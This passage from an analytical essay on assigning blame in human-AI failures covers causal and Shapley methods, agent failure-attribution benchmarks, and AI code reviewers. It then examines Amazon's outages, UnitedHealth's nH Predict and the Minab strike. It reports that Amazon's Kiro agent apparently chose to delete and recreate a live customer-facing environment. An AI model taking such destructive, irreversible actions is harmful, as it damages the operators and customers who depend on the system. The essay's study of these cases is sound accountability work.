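A *structural causal model* formalizes the replaying. It is a set of equations, each of which calculates one variable from the variables that affect it. To apply the but-for test, an analyst writes the imagined alternative as a change to one equation, keeps the other facts of the case fixed, and recalculates the outcome.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the method to a common arrangement, in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They first compare this arrangement with one in which the person decides everything:

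blameworthiness = max(0, P(error with AI and person) − P(error with person alone))

They reduce the result if decisions take less work with the AI, so a small rise in errors counts for less when the AI saves a lot of work.

One way to assign responsibility for an error is to determine whether the person would also have made it without the AI. If the person alone would have got the case right, the error was *avoidable*, and responsibility goes to the AI and whoever designed the flagging. If the person would also have got it wrong, the error was *inevitable*, and responsibility goes to the person if the AI flagged the case, or to the AI and the designer if it didn't.

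Suppose an AI reads 1,000 invoices and flags the doubtful ones for a clerk. Sixty of the 1,000 end up wrong. The clerk alone would have got 40 wrong, so the first measure is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The 60 errors divide as follows.

| Errors | What the AI did | What the clerk alone would have done | Responsible under the causal rule | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Misread the invoice without flagging it | Read it correctly | AI and designer | AI 30, clerk 0 |
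| 20 | Misread the invoice without flagging it | Misread it | AI and designer | AI 10, clerk 10 |
| 10 | Flagged it, and the clerk misread it | Misread it | Clerk | AI 0, clerk 10 |

Working alone, the clerk would have made the 30 errors in the last two rows and ten others that the AI prevented, which gives the total of 40.

The last column uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that divides a result among the contributors. It adds their contributions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that each one makes. For an invoice in the second row, start with a faultless AI, which would have flagged it, and a faultless clerk, who would have read it correctly. If we put the AI's fault in first, the invoice goes wrong and the clerk's fault adds nothing. If we put the clerk's fault in first, the AI flags the invoice, the clerk misreads it, and the AI's fault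 adds nothing. Each therefore gets

½ × (1 + 0) = ½.

Of the 60 errors, the Shapley method assigns 40 to the AI and 20 to the clerk, while the causal rule assigns 50 to the AI and the designer together and 10 to the clerk. The results differ because of the 20 invoices that the clerk never saw. The Shapley method assigns him half of those errors because he would have misread the invoices if asked. It would assign him none if we counted only what he actually did, so the result depends on what the analyst treats as a contribution.

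The causal rule isn't purely causal either, because it holds the AI responsible for all 20, although flagging them would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. That is a reasonable standard for designers, but an investigator who wants to know what would have prevented an error should leave it out. Qi and colleagues also object that Shapley shares assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task, but they don't calculate any for their own cases.

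In the test on chest X-rays, the arrangement made 158 errors. Two were inevitable and flagged, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 73 were avoidable. The rule therefore assigns 156 errors to the AI and the designer, even though more than half of those would have happened anyway.

This test used a stronger neural network in place of a doctor and a weaker one as the AI, so the researchers could run the "doctor" on every image and see what its answer would have been. A hospital can't find out what a radiologist would have decided about a scan they never saw. It could estimate how many unflagged errors were avoidable by having radiologists read a random sample of unflagged scans, but that would not show whether any particular error was avoidable.

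### AI systems that search for the faulty step

Teams of AI agents usually leave a log of their messages and actions, and researchers have tried using AI to search it for the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

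The step that caused a failure is hard to find because later steps repeat the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a log in which one agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the table with a second ranking and left out *Demon Slayer*, although the film was in the table. The answer given at step 19 was therefore five shared films instead of six, but the decisive error was at step 16. DeFA found that error by mapping which steps used information from which earlier ones, then having an AI judge whether correcting each suspect step would have saved the task.

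Results have improved greatly since 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models with no special method. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small ranking program to recognise the wording of decisive steps.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method of Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
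| Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| DeFA, by Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, by Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 logs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute, by Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 6,257 logs | – | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute, by Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 logs | – | 27.1% |

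#### Planted errors and natural ones

The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, a benchmark of planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers took successful runs, injected an error at a known step, and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. RecordRoute's accuracy on TraceElephant, which contains natural failures, was less than a third of its accuracy on Who&When Pro. TraceElephant also provided far fewer failures to learn from, so the kind of error may not explain the whole drop.

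Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that injected errors left clear signs in the logs. In 310 of 311 logs from one system in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore almost always right. Models trained on those logs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most nine points.

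On a different benchmark, a classifier that read only one step at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read everything up to that step, found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Natural errors were harder to find for the classifier but not for GPT-4.1, so a high score on injected errors is weak evidence of how well a method will find natural ones.

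Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer-service agents whose database they could reset. They replayed each failed run to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent had stopped while it could still have finished the job. The usual convention is to mark the point where it stopped, which is near the end of the run. In their data, a rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time.

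#### When experts disagree

Human experts don't always agree on which agent or step caused a failure either. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that TraceElephant's three annotators, who first worked independently, had agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts could mark as many faulty steps as they liked, and they differed over which step was at fault in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst faulted an agent for not searching the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

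In and colleagues conclude that AI systems score badly mainly because benchmarks allow only one cause per failure. This explanation is convincing for disputes about strategy, where either of two repairs might have worked, but less so for the missing film, since anyone who compares the table with the answer can see which step left it out.

These benchmarks also do little to help show whether a person made the error, because they mostly test whether a method can identify which AI agent failed. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a person by starting from a user's complaint and tracing the problem backwards. But it looks for the cause only among the agent's own steps and omissions, so if a user typed the wrong value and later complained about the result, it could never identify the user's message as the source.

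SIRCA was 36.59% and 13.51% more accurate, in relative terms, than the best rival on the two parts of Who&When. Those logs contain no complaints, so the researchers substituted a message based on the known failure, and the gains don't show that real complaints help. On telecommunications logs with real complaints, SIRCA found 32.52% more of the true causes than the best rival, again in relative terms, but its combined score for finding causes and avoiding false ones was only 9.58% higher.

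### AI reviewers and patches that look right

An AI can also check work before it causes a failure. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but the researchers used stronger tests and a later recheck to class 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

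| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

Even the best setting missed 25 of the 55 wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 83.3% are correct before review, compared with 91.2% of those Opus accepts at high effort. That makes it a useful filter, but an investigator shouldn't treat an AI reviewer's approval as evidence that the error came in later. The study didn't test human reviewers on the same patches, so its results can't show whether a person would have done better.

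It is also unclear how many of the accepted patches were wrong. The stronger tests derive from Django's official fixes and may check for behaviour that nobody asked for. Another AI compared the tests with the problem reports and judged that, of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six and did not require it for 32. Without those 32, the advantage of high effort over low was no longer statistically clear for Opus or Sonnet, and for Haiku it missed the study's stricter threshold. If a report left out a requirement, the error may be the report writer's, and both the AI that wrote the patch and the AI that approved it did what was asked.

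Remembering the official fix did not seem to help. In 107 of the 270 Opus reviews, AI coders judged that Opus had relied on its memory of that fix. Opus accepted 34 of the 48 wrong patches in those reviews (71%), compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. It may have recognised the right general idea and overlooked a difference in the patch, but the problems it remembered may also have been harder. Two of the researchers work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, though the results do not favour that use.

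### What records can settle

Records of ordinary work are less complete than benchmark logs, which usually include every step. Jarmak (2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and concludes that many apparent failures of AI models begin elsewhere in the surrounding system. To check whether this happened in a particular case, an investigator needs to know what the AI received and what happened to its output.

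Programmers have more of these records than most people. They save changes to a program in batches called *commits*. A *commit trailer*, a line at the end of a commit's description, can name an AI as co-author. *Line-level authorship* shows which commit last changed each line. Some tools also save the prompts and the AI's answers, or keep an *action log* of the commands an agent ran.

| Record | What it can settle | After a person edits the AI's work | When an agent uses a person's account |
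|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | That a person or tool declared AI help | It still covers the whole commit, including the person's lines | It may be the only sign of the agent, and the person can delete it |
| Line-level authorship | Which commit last changed a line | Even a tiny edit replaces the earlier author | The agent's lines carry the person's name |
| Saved prompts and answers | What the person asked for and what the AI returned | The person's edits are missing | They can reveal the agent's part if someone can match the session to the commit |
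| Action log | Which commands ran, when, and under which account | Edits made outside the logged tool leave no trace | The person's and the agent's commands can look the same |

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of £100 or more. An agent writes the rule correctly, but the programmer changes "at least 100" to "more than 100" before committing the code. The commit's trailer names the AI as co-author, and line-level authorship records trace the faulty line to that commit. An investigator with only these two records could easily blame the AI. If the tool saved the AI's answer, comparing it with the committed code would show that the error appeared after the AI had finished.

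The records can also make the agent's error look like the programmer's. Suppose the agent wrote "more than 100" and committed it, and a month later the programmer renamed a variable on the same line. Line-level authorship would now attribute the line to her commit. The project's history still contains the older version, so an investigator can find the real source by going back one more step. This works only if the agent's version was committed before she edited it. Otherwise, the history would contain only the mixed result.

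A saved prompt is much less useful without the AI's answer. The same prompt can produce different code on another day, particularly if the company has updated the model or the agent has read different files. Rerunning the prompt can show that the AI is capable of the error, but not that it made the error on that occasion.

Shared accounts cause the most trouble with action logs. If an agent deletes a file while signed in as a programmer, the server records that the programmer deleted it. The agent's own log may contain the same command at the same second, which would show that the agent deleted the file, but many teams don't keep that log for long. A separate account for each agent avoids the problem, provided the team also records who started the agent and what that person asked it to do. Without that record, the log identifies the agent that ran the command but not the person whose instruction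 led to it.

A missing log entry doesn't prove that an action had no effect. Jarmak describes an agent that sends a command and stops before recording the result, after which a replacement sends the same command again. An order that the shop's system placed twice in this way could look like a customer's double click.

Even complete records show only what happened. To learn whether a different step would have prevented the failure, a team has to restore the earlier state and run the work again, as Naagarajan and Streif did with their database. Software teams can often do this for an agent's actions, but not for a programmer's decision to approve the change, because she now knows where the error is.

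## Amazon's outages and the claim of user error

In December 2025, an outage hit Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Nobody outside Amazon has the logs. The company wrote an internal review, but the public has only a newspaper report based on unnamed employees and Amazon's reply to it. The two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about whether AI caused the outage.

### Two accounts of December

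The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts that four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee, also unnamed, said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

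The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person running them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, two people usually have to approve Kiro's proposed changes.

Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error" and "not AI". Someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what an account may do. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions worldwide, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. In a statement to The Decoder, AWS described the same region as one of its two in mainland China. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is probably more informative to a customer in China.

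In its post, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and does not address the report that Kiro deleted the environment. The reported length and the deletion both come from unnamed employees. Amazon did concede that AI tools were involved, but called this "a coincidence".

The dispute over a second outage was partly about which division it hit. Several employees told the Financial Times that another incident had involved Amazon Q Developer, a different AI coding tool. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Someone who read only the post could easily have concluded that no second event had happened.

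### What would have prevented it

At least three contributions to the December outage plausibly pass the but-for test.

| Contribution | Imagined change | Would the outage have happened? | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Kiro makes a smaller repair | Almost certainly not | Unnamed employees |
| The engineer's role allowed the deletion | A narrower role blocks it | No | Amazon |
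| Nobody else had to approve the change | A colleague reviews it first | Not if the colleague objects | Financial Times report |

Tighter permissions would most clearly have prevented the deletion, because a system that blocks a command does not rely on anyone's judgement. Requiring a second person's approval is the least certain to have prevented it, since a colleague might have approved the deletion too. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a second crew member made no detectable difference.

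The engineer's supervision may also belong in the table. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting. So either someone had changed it, or the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked. If he approved it, he missed an error he could have caught, but if he had switched off the requests, he had no chance to catch it. The phrase "without intervention" fits the changed setting better, but Amazon's statements don't establish which happened.

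It is also unclear who the "user" in "user error" was. The engineer ran Kiro, but an administrator may have set up the role months earlier. Amazon told the Financial Times only that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If someone else granted those permissions, the configuration error was not the engineer's, although most readers will take "user error" to mean the engineer's error. The engineer could then end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

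Both accounts can therefore be true. The employees described the action that took the system down, and Amazon described the gap in its controls that allowed it. The accounts conflict over Amazon's words "not AI", which may be right if Amazon means that Kiro had no defect and stayed within its permissions. But if the employees' account is accurate, Kiro's choice was a cause of the outage, and the words are wrong if Amazon means to deny that.

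### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon mainly argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or through manual action. This argument has merit, because a role that lets someone delete a live system is dangerous whoever holds it. An engineer could type the name of the wrong environment, or run a script with one faulty line. Narrowing the role's permissions would prevent these accidents as well as Kiro's, which improving Kiro's judgement would not do.

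Access controls exist because people and programs sometimes make bad decisions. When the controls fail to stop one, a team that wants to prevent the next outage has good reason to fix the controls first. A company that recorded the event only as an AI failure might restrict Kiro but leave the role's permissions unchanged, and the next person with that role could cause the same outage by hand.

People with no AI product to protect sometimes reach a similar conclusion. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, erased a database holding years of course material while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the agent had treated the live site as safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent"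 and had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Amazon's argument shows only that the outage *could* have happened without AI, while the but-for test depends on whether it *would* have. An engineer working by hand with the same broad role would still have had to decide to delete a live environment. He might have done so, but his role allowing it is no evidence that he would have.

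The argument is also too broad. An agent that works through an engineer's account can do only what that account allows, so a person using the account could always have done the same thing. By this reasoning, no outage that an agent caused this way would count as an AI failure, however reckless the agent had been.

To show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to compare error rates. Suppose that engineers whose roles give them too much access make 10,000 changes by hand and delete something vital once, while agents with the same roles make 10,000 similar changes and do it ten times. Doing the agents' work by hand would have avoided about nine of those ten deletions, even though a person could have made any one of them and narrower roles would have prevented them all. If the agents had made only one such deletion, there would be little reason to single out AI.

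Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but The Decoder reports no figures to support this. Evidence of more mistakes with AI tools would be hard to find if Amazon recorded outages like December's only as access-control errors.

### March 2026 and the deleted line

Amazon's shopping site failed for six hours on a Thursday in early March, two weeks after the Kiro story. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained on Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and that Amazon initially blamed "a software code deployment".

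According to the Financial Times, this was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff by email that the site's availability had "not been good recently". He planned to use part of a weekly operations meeting for a "deep dive" into the problems.

A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure affected a lot at once. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025 and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

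The evidence for the deleted line is better than the evidence for what Kiro did in December, because it doesn't depend on an unnamed employee's memory. The Financial Times saw both versions of the document, and Nolan reports that CNBC also viewed internal documents containing the line.

The reason for the deletion is unknown. A manager may have found the line embarrassing, or someone may have checked it against the incident reviews and found it wrong. First drafts often contain guesses, so the original wording isn't necessarily more accurate.

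Amazon responded in a post that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools "in any way", and that none had involved AI-written code. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The post does not mention the deleted line.

Everything in Amazon's reply could be accurate even if "Gen-AI assisted changes" contributed to the trend described in the original note. That trend stretched over several months, while Amazon was describing outages within a single week, so one AI-related incident that week doesn't rule out several more in the months before. The denial about AI-written code doesn't contradict the note either, because an engineer can follow an AI's advice and write every line of a change himself.

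#### Advice from an outdated wiki

In the one incident Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a "user error" have a broader impact than it should have.

"User error" describes this sequence poorly. Someone left outdated information on the wiki, and the AI tool turned it into advice. The engineer missed the error and acted on the advice, and Amazon's systems then failed to contain the damage. His action was a cause, but he did not make the error in the advice. If a senior colleague had given him the same advice after misremembering an old page, a fair review would surely mention the colleague.

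Whether the AI's advice passes the but-for test depends on how the engineer would otherwise have looked for the answer. If he had searched the wiki himself, he might have found the same page and made the same mistake. But the page might have had an old date or a link to a newer procedure that the AI's answer left out. The word "inferred" suggests that the advice went beyond what the page stated. Without seeing the page and the advice, outsiders can't tell how much the AI added to the original error.

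The engineer may not have been careless. Amazon describes no evidence that should have warned him, so outsiders can't assume automation bias. If he had no reason to doubt the advice, his action was an error only in the sense that it turned out badly.

Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to defend, since the same post attributes the inaccurate advice to an AI tool. Perhaps Amazon means that AI did not determine the size of the outage. A small mistake became a large failure because the systems did not contain it, whatever had prompted it. That may well be the most useful finding for preventing a repeat, but it makes the engineer's error less important as well as the AI's.

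Amazon's post now attributes the advice to "an AI tool", but Roytburg quotes it as saying "an agent", so the company may have changed the wording. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people blamed an AI more when it had more freedom to choose, so a company has some reason to prefer "tool".

### Which safeguards followed

The changes a company makes after a failure can show what it thinks went wrong better than its press statements do. Amazon has confirmed some of the reported changes but denied the one aimed most directly at AI.

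| Event | Reported safeguard | Main target | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | Mandatory peer review for production access | Permissions and people | Confirmed |
| December | Staff training | People | Not mentioned in its post |
| March | Senior approval of AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | AI use | Denied |
| March | "Controlled friction" when changing critical parts of the retail site | Critical changes, perhaps including those made without AI | Not mentioned in its post |
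| March | Updated internal guidance | People and the information they use | Confirmed |

The Decoder argues that introducing safeguards only after the December event casts doubt on Amazon's claim of user error. The timing is weak evidence against the claim, since a company would be expected to add peer review and training after a user error. But the safeguards don't show that Amazon was right either, because peer review for access to live systems would help whether an engineer worked by hand or let an agent use his account.

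None of the reported safeguards changes Kiro itself, for example by preventing it from deleting live systems. Amazon said it had introduced "numerous" safeguards but did not list them all, so it may have made such a change. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes how a Kiro team later limited an agent that investigates alarms. Reading data accounts for 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and an engineer decides what to do. Somarouthu doesn't present these limits as a response to the outage.

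According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's email said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement, and it called reports of new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools "false". The email described what Treadwell intended to introduce, so Amazon may have dropped the plan. The Financial Times may also have misread the email.

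However, Amazon denies only that it has a separate rule for AI-assisted changes. It could still have added checks on everyone's changes to checkout or pricing, whether or not they used AI. "Controlled friction", a phrase CNBC quoted from Treadwell's note, could mean such checks. CNBC also reported his admission that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not fully established. Roytburg concludes that AI-assisted changes now get more scrutiny, whatever Amazon calls it. The quotations support more scrutiny of critical changes, but they don't establish a separate rule for AI-assisted ones.

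The peer review that followed the December outage doesn't contradict this denial, because it governed access to live systems at AWS, while the March reports concerned the use of AI in Amazon's retail business.

Other writers have since repeated the disputed claims as facts. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says that Amazon introduced more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, and recommends that other companies require such reviews for critical work. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, mention "AI coding agents causing infrastructure outages" without noting Amazon's objection. The news story they cite was more cautious, and its headline attributed the claim to a report.

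### Who benefits from each description

Amazon both uses and sells Kiro, which, as GeekWire points out, makes stories about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. A misconfigured role is embarrassing, but it doesn't give customers a reason to avoid an AI product. Unnamed sources in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. That target would be harder to reach if engineers thought the tools broke things.

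This interest is a reason to give less weight to the words "not AI", but it doesn't make Amazon's claim about the permissions false. The employees, who had no obvious wish to protect Kiro, partly supported that claim by describing an agent with an operator's permissions and no second approval. Amazon's admission that AI tools were involved is also credible because it went against the company's interest.

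The unnamed employees may have had their own reasons to blame the AI. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026 while it was promoting AI as a source of efficiency, so some staff may have resented the tools. An engineer who feared being blamed for an outage would also have had a reason to blame the agent. Agreement among four people is weaker evidence if they all learned what happened from the same internal review, and readers can't check whether they did.

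Companies sometimes prefer to blame the AI rather than a person. Killoran and Park warn that an institution may deflect criticism by suggesting that "the algorithm made the decision", which hides the choices of the people who designed and deployed it. They argue that public blame of an AI can still be a useful clue to where the wider system failed. In the Kiro case, an investigator who started from the complaints about the agent would soon get to the permissions and the missing approval. A company's preferred explanation depends partly on whether it sells the AI and what it has promised customers about human decisions.

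#### UnitedHealth's defence

The American insurer UnitedHealth also says people, not its software, were responsible for a disputed outcome. Its tool nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others in a database. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that the company used nH Predict to deny care.

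A UnitedHealth spokesperson said that year that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" (quoted in the Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) argues that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, may approve care but not deny it, and that only a physician can issue a denial, after reviewing the patient's case individually. It describes nH Predict as a support tool for planning care.

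Amazon says that a person made an error, whereas UnitedHealth says that people made the decisions and denies wrongdoing. UnitedHealth stated in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The surviving contract claims in the lawsuit depend on whether the company kept to those terms, so its defense depends on people having made the decisions.

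A physician's signature on every denial would not show how much the tool mattered. Potter, a critic of the company, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If physicians felt the same pressure, the projection could have determined many decisions even if a human made every one. Applying the but-for test would mean asking whether a patient's coverage would have continued if the tool had projected 30 days instead of 20.

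The "90% error rate" that critics often quote has a similar problem. Potter explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that the company or an outside reviewer reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials might have a very different error rate, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Even the 18 reversals count as the tool's errors only if the tool made the decisions, and if UnitedHealth's account is right, physicians made them.

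In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota, 2026), the judge left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, but ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions and about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. These documents could show whether employees were free to depart from the tool's projections.

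The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after 2019, when the insurer began using both nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that ran it. Because the software arrived together with new staff and procedures, the increase alone isn't enough to tell which of them caused it. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still in pre-trial disputes in August.

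## The Minab school strike and the early blame on AI

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south. A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of the base.

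The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, as O'Connor recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. Critics blamed AI for the Minab strike before anyone had described what part it played, whereas in Amazon's case, employees had described what the agent did before the company denied that AI had caused its outage.

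Published death tolls vary, and the higher ones come from Iranian officials and state media. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, while AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites state media for 168 people in all. Either state media changed the figure or one of the outlets mistook the number of children for the total. Later counts are lower and more detailed. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). O'Connor was still using that total in late November. The UN mission's count of 157 is the latest independent one, although AP noted in September that there had been no final accounting.

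The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP. The error therefore lay in the decision to aim at the building, not in missiles straying from the base next door. Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026) that the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly. That finding doesn't rule out that officers believed the building was still military. The White House rejected the findings.

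### From AI to human error

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes AI as a prime suspect in the first days after the strike. Earlier reports had linked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were quarrelling in public. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary asking, among other things, how far the strikes on Iran had relied on AI. These were good reasons to ask about AI, but they were not evidence about how the school became a target.

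On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military inquiry. Officers at US Central Command, which directs the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose coding labelled the school as a military target. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. Officials thought this unlikely and attributed the strike to a common kind of human error in wartime.

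A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The New York Times stressed that nobody had yet explained why the old information went unchecked.

### A record that nobody corrected

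The military label had once been right but became outdated. The New York Times found that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images later showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, and that commanders never received the information. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

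"Outdated human intelligence" is therefore a poor description of the failure, because an analyst had found the correct answer almost seven years before the strike. That answer was lost between two systems, so the error occurred in a handover, as it did with the clerk's ambiguous "total". An investigator who blamed the analysts as a group would also be blaming the one who was right.

Old photographs don't fully explain the error either. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that an image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both details are correct, even the old pictures showed a school. Either nobody looked at them closely, or people trusted the label without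 looking.

Senior officers did receive a different warning, according to a CNN report of 7 July relayed in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. They were sent messages that intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", but the targets went onto the strike list anyway. The messages seem to have concerned targets in general, so they didn't identify this one as a school, but they gave commanders a reason to check.

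### What Maven did with the site

Reports disagree about the software's role. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder says that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure covers the whole campaign and doesn't show that Claude suggested the school. Albergotti thought the compound probably came from a list people had compiled over decades, because the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

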